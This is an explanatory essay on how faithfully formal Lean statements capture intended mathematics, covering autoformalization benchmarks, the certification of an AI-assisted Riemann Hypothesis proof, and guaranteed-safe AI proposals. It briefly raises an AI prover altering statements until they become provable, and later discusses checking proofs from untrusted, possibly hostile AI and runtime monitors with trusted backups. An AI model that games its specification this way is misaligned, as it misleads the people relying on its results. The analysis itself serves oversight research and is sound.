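Developers usually report separate scores for autoformalization (AI translation of ordinary language into Lean) and for proving. On miniF2F, the best published scores were about 97% for autoformalization and 69% for proving. If the two kinds of failure were independent, a system doing both would succeed on about 67% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues combined existing translators and provers, compared the resulting theorems with the original problems, and reported a best result of about 36%.

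Their fuller results show how much depends on the scoring rule. The strongest pair on the test half was the Kimina autoformalizer with the prover Goedel-V2-7B. If every proof that Lean accepts counts, the pair solved 77.5% of the problems. If proofs of excessively simplified theorems get no credit, it solved 49.2%. So more than a third of the accepted proofs were proofs of the wrong theorem, at least by the strict standard. (The paper's abstract describes an improvement from 40% to 70% after the corrections, but these figures seem to belong to two different provers.)

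On the corrected benchmark, the same pair scored 74.2% under the lenient rule and 69.7% under the strict one, so most of the gap disappeared. The translators had worked from the English texts, not from miniF2F's own Lean versions, which suggests that much of the error came from English texts that already differed from the competition problems.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Lean experts judge the translations. On the original test half, with one attempt per problem, the experts accepted 88.1% of translations from the Kimina autoformalizer, 55.3% from Herald, another specialised translator, and 46.3% from OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini. Some of the failures may be malformed translations that Lean rejected, rather than valid statements with the wrong meaning. Herald's published figure of 97% came from an AI judge and allowed up to 128 attempts per problem.

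### Aristotle on a textbook

In a much-quoted result, the mathematician Igor Rivin reported running Aristotle on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis* (*From 67% to 97%*, posted on GitHub as igorrivin, 2026). Aristotle produced a complete proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the machine-written formal statements were faithful. On these numbers, about 250 of the accepted proofs did not prove what the book asked.

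One of the examples is a clear misformalization. The book asks for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that a way exists but not that it is the only one. In the other two, it proved some helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem. Those proofs are unfinished, which a reader would notice much more easily than a subtly weakened theorem. The note gives no breakdown of the failures, so the share of proofs that would mislead a reader could be well below a third.

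The 67.3% is also weakly supported. The note doesn't identify who or what judged faithfulness. Three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (igorrivin, 2026) had compared seven AI models on 222 problems from the same book, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. If an AI model also judged the 823, the figure includes that model's errors, both unfaithful statements it accepted and faithful ones it rejected. The note also promotes its author's own system, which it credits with 97.4%.

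Errors may also come from the source text. The *Polya-Szego Evaluation Report* describes an AI check of 470 of the book's solutions that found serious faults in 25, attributed to scanning errors or corrupted data. If the problem texts came from the same scans, some of the 823 may have been garbled before Aristotle received them.

An earlier report on the same project, *From 2.8% to 100%* (January 2026), announced that Aristotle had verified all 80 formalizations from the book. It treated Aristotle's ability to correct formalization errors as a strength, but a prover allowed to change statements until it can prove them might reach 100% without proving the intended theorems.

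Mathematicians who worked closely with Aristotle got better results. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes eight solutions to problems from a long-running list of open questions in group theory. In most cases, Aristotle wrote a correct formal statement that needed little editing. When it went wrong, it chose a different definition from the intended one or combined parts of several. This doesn't contradict the 67.3%, because the eight cases were all successes, the problems were selected partly because Mathlib already covered much of the background, and the mathematicians had settled on definitions for Aristotle to use.

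*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reports that a plasma physics project sent 220 statements to Aristotle, which proved 111 and disproved 28, or about one in five of those it settled. Some of the false statements lacked a technical condition, and others were mathematically wrong however they were translated. The one-in-five rate does not count any statements that were true but weaker than intended.

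### Comparing the rates

| Statements | Who wrote them | Who judged them | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 488 problems | People, for the most part | Lean experts | More than half differ, 17% grossly |
| *Formal Conjectures*, 100 sampled | People, later with AI help | Its maintainers, with AI help | At least 14% |
| Kimina autoformalizer, 244 problems | AI | Lean experts | About 12%, perhaps including malformed output |
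| Herald, 244 problems | AI | Lean experts | About 45%, perhaps including malformed output |
| Aristotle, 823 problems | AI | Not stated, possibly an AI model | About 33% |

The table doesn't show whether people or AI systems translate more faithfully. Kimina's 12% and the 14% in DeepMind's collection aren't directly comparable, because Kimina translated competition and textbook problems, many of which need only standard definitions, while half of DeepMind's sample came from research. DeepMind's 14% also covers hand-written and AI-assisted statements together. Kimina's 12% may be too low, since its accuracy fell to 79.5% on the corrected test half, and Ospanov and colleagues suspect that it had seen the original problems in training. A fair comparison would give the same unpublished problems to people and AI systems and have judges assess the translations without knowing who wrote them, which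 none of these studies did.

Benchmarks that exist in earlier and later versions provide better evidence that checking helps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 13 certified defects in a November 2023 version of miniF2F and 6 in a later version of the same port. ProofNet had 5, and its corrected version had 1. But these counts cover only the defects that a program can certify, which are also the easiest for people to find and fix.

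The rates also depend on how people choose which statements to check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked their 20 repaired problems because the originals had proven defects, so their results measure how defects affect scores, not how common defects are. Famous benchmarks get audited because many people use them, while a definition in a private project may get no second reader. Of the studies here, only the DeepMind audit drew a random sample from a larger collection, and it left out the open problems.

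The count of repaired errors is a lower bound because someone has to notice an error before it can be repaired. If a statement is slightly weaker than intended but still hard to prove, people may never notice. If 14% of all 7,559 statements in DeepMind's collection were unfaithful, that would be about 1,060, more than three times the 291 repaired so far. The comparison is rough because the sample came from an earlier release and excluded open problems, but it suggests that the list of repairs is far from complete.

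Researchers were still reporting new errors in miniF2F four years after its release. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, note that one team found five in April 2025. Ospanov and colleagues, who include Yousefzadeh, then counted 16 unprovable statements in their hand check. All 488 problems had been public throughout, and Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate that a person who knows Lean could have proved the whole set in several months.

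## How do mathematicians check that a statement says what was meant?

An open problem has no proof yet, so mathematicians have to check its formal statement in other ways. The Riemann Hypothesis is a useful example because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it when Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026.

The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function, ζ. For a complex number s whose real part is above 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. There is exactly one way to extend this function to every other complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and all further negative even numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that its other zeros all have real part 1/2. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,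 reproduces Mathlib's statement. Here it is, slightly rearranged and with comments added:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →             -- if s is a zero
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →  -- other than -2, -4, -6, ...
    s ≠ 1 →                         -- and s is not 1
    s.re = 1 / 2                    -- then its real part is one half
```

### Expert reading

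A reviewer compares the Lean statement with the source and asks whether they mean the same thing, which takes some knowledge of Lean. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, excludes the zeros at −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the excluded zeros start at −2. Functions in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib's ζ has some value at 1, and the condition s ≠ 1 makes that value irrelevant. The real part of s is a real number, so 1/2 means one half. If these were natural numbers, Lean would compute 1/2 as 0.

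*Formal Conjectures* describes how that last point can go wrong. Suppose a problem asks a solver to complete 1/2 × 2 = ? in Lean. Lean looks at both sides before deciding what kind of numbers to use, so it would accept either the natural number 0 or the rational number 1. The maintainers therefore declare the kind of number before anyone fills in the answer.

Experts can catch any kind of error by reading a statement, including a mistake in the source. But they tend to fill in a missing condition in their heads without noticing, and the 14 unfaithful statements in DeepMind's random sample had already passed review.

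Sometimes the source has several possible meanings and someone has to choose one. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an earlier trial in which a prover attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. One of the others, Problem 741, is about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains. That share may never settle to a single value, so mathematicians also use upper and lower densities. The prover disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the claim for lower density is still open. Checking the proofs doesn't show which density Erdős meant.

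### Test lemmas

DeepMind's collection has 2,144 test lemmas and another 608 basic facts about new definitions, which together make up 36% of its statements. The maintainers ask contributors to supply such facts with each new definition. Lean's `decide` command proves many of them automatically by a finite calculation. No polynomial could meet the collection's early definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients. A simple test lemma stating that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the error.

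A test catches a wrong definition only if it checks a case where that definition gives the wrong value. Suppose someone defined ζ in Lean only as the infinite sum. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so this function would be 0 wherever the real part of s is 1 or less. It would pass the test ζ(2) = π²/6, because the sum converges at 2, but fail the test ζ(0) = −1/2. An author who had forgotten that ζ is also defined where the sum diverges might well write only the first test.

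Two general facts about ζ are more useful than any number of sample values, because together they determine the function everywhere except at 1. ζ equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of its input is above 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Mathlib contains proofs of both, so a reviewer can read those two theorems and skip Mathlib's complicated construction of ζ.

Contributors can also state known cases alongside an open one. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, is that certain square matrices exist in every size 4k. Mathematicians have confirmed this for every k up to 166, and 167 is the first open case. If a prover disproved the formal version of a confirmed case, the definition would be wrong.

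Test lemmas check definitions, so they don't detect errors in how a theorem combines those definitions. The maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped used only standard Mathlib definitions, and every test of those definitions would have passed.

### Later theorems and known equivalents

A definition probably behaves as intended if mathematicians can prove substantial theorems from it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the theory of ζ and the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. The usual proof relies on relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions, and it would have failed if their definition had been badly wrong.

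But that proof uses these functions only where the real part is at least 1. The Riemann Hypothesis is about zeros whose real part is between 0 and 1, so Dirichlet's theorem is only weak evidence that the definitions are right in that region. The two general facts about ζ are much stronger evidence.

Once someone has proved a formal statement, the main worry is that it is weaker than intended, or about something else. If it is stronger than intended, it does no harm, because the intended claim follows from it. One way to rule out a weak statement is to use it to prove something that is known to be as hard as the original problem. In 2002, for example, Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to this inequality for every whole number n ≥ 1:

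σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ)

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The inequality involves neither complex numbers nor ζ, so it is much easier to state correctly. If Mathlib's statement had been a trivial variant of the Riemann Hypothesis, it would not have helped prove the inequality, and anyone trying to prove it would have had to prove the Riemann Hypothesis from scratch.

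According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland tested Alpöge's result by checking whether he could use it to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Such a test requires someone to formalize the proof of the equivalence first, which can be a large project.

### Trying to disprove the statement

DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, and regularly on the rest of the collection, to look for proofs and disproofs. Quickly finding either one for a supposedly open problem suggests that the statement is faulty.

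A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green shows the kind of error that a disproof can expose. The problem asks whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some member of A plus some member of B must be composite. Green meant the question for large N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. That version was false because when N is 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The maintainers changed the statement to cover only sufficiently large N.

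A prover's failure to find a disproof is weaker evidence. DeepMind ran AlphaProof on its 100 sampled statements ten times at each of two search budgets, and AlphaProof disproved none of them. The audit later found four that were unprovable as written. Some of the four may also be impossible to disprove, but the result suggests that a prover can miss errors that readers find. Provers also can't easily detect a slight change in meaning that leaves a statement hard, because both the altered statement and the intended one are hard to prove or disprove.

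### Statements fixed before the proof

When the same person writes the statement and the proof, they may adjust the statement to suit the proof, perhaps without noticing. Using a statement that someone else published beforehand prevents this. DeepMind's collection has supplied such statements for three major results in 2026.

On 19 July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that a polynomial map from n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. He also announced a positive answer to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning complex-number coordinates that fit together smoothly. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Lean proofs of statements already in the collection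 confirmed both results.

The existing statement probably mattered more for the Hopf problem than for the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian counterexample is an explicit formula, and anyone with computer algebra software can check that its Jacobian determinant is constant and that it has no inverse. A complex structure on a sphere is a more elaborate object, so anyone relying on the Lean proof needs to know that the definitions are right.

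Charles Fefferman's official description of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Navier–Stokes prize problem lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Alternative A is that the equations always have a smooth solution for a fluid that fills all of space and has no external force acting on it. Alternative B is the same claim for flows that repeat periodically. Alternatives C and D are that, in these two settings respectively, some smooth starting flow and smooth external force have no physically reasonable solution that stays smooth for all time.

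OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's Lean theorem is the collection's own statement, with changes only to imports, labels, namespace and notation. But C allows an external force and A does not, so both could be true, and it is still open whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. This may be partly why mathematicians dispute whether OpenAI answered the original question, even though C and D are both on the official list.

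Fixing a statement in advance also preserves any error already in it. An update to the library a Lean statement depends on can change the statement's meaning, so DeepMind publishes frozen releases tied to particular versions of Lean and Mathlib.

### The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combined several of these methods in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures covering 65 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system gets credit for proving a conjecture or its negation.

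Fifty of the conjectures came from DeepMind's collection and had already been reviewed. When the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. The other 18 came from an autoformalization pipeline, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem. If a problem was ambiguous, he picked the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one. This guards against a repeat of Problem 124, where a prover answered an easy question that Erdős had asked in print.

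The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but a question whose answer is a number doesn't fit a prove-or-disprove format, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned it into three conjectures, one for each value.

If the 14% error rate in DeepMind's sample applied here, about seven of the 50 borrowed statements would be unfaithful. The benchmark's results suggest that few of them, if any, have a trivial proof or disproof. Five AI models each attempted all 68 conjectures once, with up to $300 to spend on each conjecture. Only GPT-6 Astra resolved any, and it resolved two. If a statement were trivial to prove or disprove, at least one of the other four models would probably have resolved it. The results don't rule out slight shifts in meaning that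 leave a problem hard.

One of Astra's two successes was a disproof of Problem 74, which it achieved in all six attempts, including additional runs outside the benchmark. The proof seems to address the intended question, although such consistent success could also have come from a loophole in the formal statement. The problem concerns infinite graphs in which every part with n points can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) lines. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. Astra's proof gives an f for which three colours are always enough, and Adamczewski and Bloom think that the argument works for an f that grows roughly like log n / log log n. A loophole would be unlikely to produce such a specific theorem about colouring.

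### Certifying the Riemann Hypothesis

Kevin Buzzard set out his four questions for any proof "verified in Lean" on the Xena Project blog on 12 November, according to Xataka. Eight days later Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, using Buzzard's questions as criteria:

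1. The statement is correct. It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some in other programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that contains no runnable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

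The third criterion needs special tools because reading the last line of the proof isn't enough. Alpöge's main file contains a theorem called `riemannHypothesis` that is stated as a proof of `RiemannHypothesis`, but any of the library's 175,187 modules could in principle have changed what that name, or a term its definition depends on, refers to.

So the communities put the statement in a separate short file that imports only Mathlib. In place of the proof, the file has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Sutherland's version, which he calls the challenge, contains all five main theorems that Alpöge claimed. Comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in the challenge and the submission, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program, con-leche, does its own comparison, and it matched all five theorems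 on the evening of the announcement.

Sutherland also checked that his Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that his exported challenge matched one that another group had published. These checks matter because a comparison with a corrupted copy of Mathlib would prove nothing about the real one.

Claude took part in both the proof and the checking. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, and Claude wrote con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). A blind spot shared by the proof and the checks seems unlikely to matter here, because comparator reached the same result as con-leche and many other people compiled the library. The certification also mentions a formal proof, relative to set theory, that con-leche cannot accept a false proof.

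Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate set of checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. It also gives the five theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the intended claims. Four of them concern Dirichlet L-functions. News reports often credit Alpöge with proving the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians sometimes use for a claim about a much wider class of functions, which these theorems don't cover. The joint certification mentions only the original Riemann Hypothesis.

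The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but has not yet recognised the proof as one. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under the prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, then wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". No journal had yet published a complete human-readable account. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

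### How much people have to read

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, after four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct. The referees had to follow the argument itself, so a longer proof meant more work.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, people had to judge only Mathlib's one-line statement, however long the proof was. Alpöge could see what his proof established even though, as Mint (2026) reports, he told readers that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein has also checked a shortened proof dated 25 November, and nobody had to judge the statement again because it hadn't changed.

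This works because the definitions that line depends on were already reliable. The challenge file is short, but with its dependencies it comes to 51,692 definitions and theorems, about 3.5% of the 1,468,418 in the full proof. Many of these are probably lemmas that Lean needs before it will accept a definition, and their wording doesn't affect what the Riemann Hypothesis means. The definitions do affect it, but nobody rereads them all for each new theorem. Mathematicians trust them because other people have reviewed, tested and built on them for years.

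A theorem about a newer concept has less support of this kind. DeepMind's collection includes 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its conjectures need but Mathlib doesn't yet have. Anyone relying on a proof of one of those conjectures has to check the new definitions as well as the statement, and the definitions may be longer than the statement.

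## What does guaranteed-safe AI ask of a specification?

To accept Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people had to judge one line of Lean and trust the definitions behind it. Some researchers want to divide AI safety work in the same way, so that a machine checks a long proof and people check a short statement. In AI safety, the statement is that an AI system behaves acceptably, so it has to describe what people want and part of the physical world.

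Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a family of such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof or certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that testing alone can't provide a comparable guarantee, because testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

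### The guarantee as a bound

In a simple form, the guarantee is:

for every m in M: P(φ | π, m) ≥ 1 − ε

- π is the AI system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from everything it has observed and done so far.
- m is a world model. Given the state of the world and an action, it supplies the probabilities of what happens next and what the system observes.
- M is the accepted set, which contains every world model that people regard as a possible description of the system's surroundings.
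- φ is the specification, a condition that any course of events either meets or fails.
- P(φ | π, m) is the probability that events meet φ when the system follows π in a world that works as m describes.
- ε is the largest probability of failure that people will tolerate.

Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid. The specification φ might be that the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for the next day, and ε might be one in 10,000. M might contain one model for each pattern of demand that engineers consider possible. The verifier would then have to show that, under every pattern, the frequency has at most a one in 10,000 chance of leaving this range.

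This guarantee is demanding because it must hold for every model in the set. If the system fails with probability 0.1% under one model and 5% under another, ε can't be smaller than 5%. Averaging the two with 90% of the weight on the first model would give 0.59%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow either approach. Sets suit uncertainty to which nobody can assign sensible probabilities, and they suggest handling human behaviour this way, with the model listing what a person might do and the verifier checking every case.

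If the engineers' assumptions contradict each other, M is empty and the bound holds for any system, however dangerous. This is the safety counterpart of a vacuous theorem. A simple test would be to exhibit one model in M.

The paper's appendix gives a more general formal definition. A specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible set. The bound above is the case where the value is a probability and the permissible set runs from 1 − ε to 1.

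The appendix also seems to contain a small misformalization. It allows a verifier to run indefinitely and produce increasingly accurate estimates, each a set of possible values. A more accurate estimate should be a smaller set, but the condition as written requires each set to contain the earlier ones. A verifier that narrowed its estimate from "between 0 and 1" to "between 0.99 and 1" would break the rule. The intended meaning is clear and the slip does no harm, but it occurs in the definition of a guaranteed-safe system, in a paper whose 17 authors include specialists in formal verification.

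### Grades of specification and world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rate kinds of specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if people implemented it successfully. The table below adds a last column to their scale, showing where human intent enters.

| Level | Specification | Where intent enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nowhere |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference | The judges' verdicts |
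| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The wording, as the AI system interprets it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The formal rules |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | The logic and the networks' training data |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and people audit | The audit of the parts |
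| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | The formal rules |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | Whatever process settles what people want |

The condition "if people implemented it successfully" assumes the specification gap has already been closed. The scale mostly measures how much a specification covers rather than how faithful it is. A Level 3 rule that a robot arm must stay inside its cage could be exactly right, while a Level 6 definition of harm could omit something important. Level 5 has the same weakness as test lemmas, because an audit of the parts can miss an error in how they fit together.

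World models have a similar scale from 0 to 5:

- At Level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data.
- Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data.
- At Level 2, machine learning produces many candidate causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature.
- At Level 3, experts fully audit the causal models.
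- At Level 4, someone has formally verified that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 has no world model either, but here the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 suits claims that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a program always returning a sorted list. Designers can mix levels within one system, for instance by treating its sensors more rigorously than its interactions with people.

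Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 and think strong guarantees need at least Level 8. At that level, the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At Level 9 it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

### What the authors say about obtaining a specification

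Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the specification gap from the start. It is the first argument they summarise for worrying about advanced AI.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI describe specification as routine for many automatic controllers, where engineers can require that a robot avoids collisions or that a drone stays in a safe region. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify. Whether advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

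Designers often replace a concept like harm with a proxy that is easier to measure. The proxy may match the concept in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. A strong prover exposes flaws in a formal statement in the same way.

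Another approach is to infer what people want from data. But most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is, and the learned result is hard to audit because people usually can't interpret it. A third approach is to deliberately demand more than safety requires, for example that the system has no incentive to influence anything outside its task. This does no harm to safety, but it may rule out useful systems.

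In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm, which they present only as a starting point. Roughly, an event harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI system sends an ambulance that arrives in 12 minutes, when another choice would have got it there in 9. The system has harmed the patient if the default is an official target of 10 minutes, but not if it is the local average of 15 minutes. The answer depends on which default somebody chooses.

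They say less about how to check a specification. They expect AI systems to help by criticising proposed specifications and generating cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also want regulators and the public to be able to examine specifications, and would ideally have collective deliberation set the acceptable level of risk.

Their plan for training better provers includes a more automatic check of translations. It would count a formal statement as a correct translation if a prover proves it and it is as useful for proving other statements as the informal original. The usefulness test would catch most of the mistranslations, much as deriving known equivalents of the Riemann Hypothesis helps check a formalization of it, though a slightly weakened theorem might still pass.

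### Missing the intent and missing the world

A system can formally satisfy the bound and still do something unacceptable. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxins or other substances that damage human health, and its world model relates molecular structure to disease.

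If the world model predicts that a sequence is harmless and it turns out to produce a toxin, the error is in the world model, because the specification covered this case. Now suppose the specification counts only direct effects on the human body, and someone orders part of a virus that kills wheat but can't infect people. The system approves the order even if the world model correctly predicts the ruined harvest. The proof is valid and the prediction is accurate, but the specification doesn't capture what its writers wanted.

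The two errors differ in how people can find them. Observations can contradict a world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs. If events don't match the predictions, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. This monitoring wouldn't catch the wheat virus, because everything would happen as predicted, and somebody would have to notice that the outcome is bad.

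Designers can also allow for world-model error in the guarantee itself. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and a proof shows that the system always meets its specification over n steps in the model. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. If δ is one in a million, the bound for 1,000 steps is 99.9%. Shorter runs also raise the bound, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

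If the proof also allows a failure probability of ε within the model, we can put the sources of failure together:

P(unacceptable outcome) ≤ ε + [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] + P(events meet φ, but the outcome is unacceptable)

A stronger proof reduces ε, and a better world model reduces the term in square brackets. Neither reduces the last term, the specification gap, and there is no obvious way to estimate it.

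An incomplete specification can also lead to an incomplete world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification. If the specification leaves out crops, the modellers have no reason to include them in the world model, and people who read its predictions would see nothing about wheat.

### A proof from an AI system that nobody trusts

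*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a version of guaranteed-safe AI designed for systems that may be cleverer than people and hostile to them. Even such a system can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation, so people can rely on the proof without trusting whatever produced it. The paper cites one checker, for the proof language Metamath, that is about 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the two proposals are not independent.

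In their design, software carries a proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware runs only software that has one. Similar rules would apply to specialised machines, so a DNA synthesiser would not start work without a proof of safety. Other rules would govern changes to the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure, and the highest-level rules might encode basic human values.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, creating the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI systems helping to ensure it includes every desirable property. In 2023 they considered the code and the proof the two really hard steps. AI systems have since produced formal proofs millions of lines long, while people still find errors in much shorter formal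 statements. If software follows mathematics, the specification will become the harder part.

Letting AI systems help write the specification weakens the original argument. A proof checker can't detect that an AI system has left a condition out of the specification, and a new safety specification would not have the long public history of Mathlib's definitions.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only reliable approach. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that way. This argument is about a property that someone has already stated formally, and it doesn't help anyone choose one.

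Even their simple examples need careful specification. They write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also report that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. A lock that opened only for the correct code would have met its specification throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

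They don't claim to know how to formalise "Don't harm humans". They reply that provable safety can achieve a lot in areas such as cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write, and they leave open which broader principles people could make precise enough.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British research agency, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed safeguards for AI in safety-critical and business-critical work, ending with a proof-of-concept demonstration. At the launch, ARIA (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails for a particular application, such as balancing electricity grids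 or optimising clinical trials. People would express their intent by agreeing on the guardrails.

The programme had three parts. One would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, another would develop the machine learning needed to use those tools, and the last would apply the results. ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in late 2025 and put the money into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. An August 2026 copy of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marks the machine-learning part, with its £18 million grant, as cancelled.

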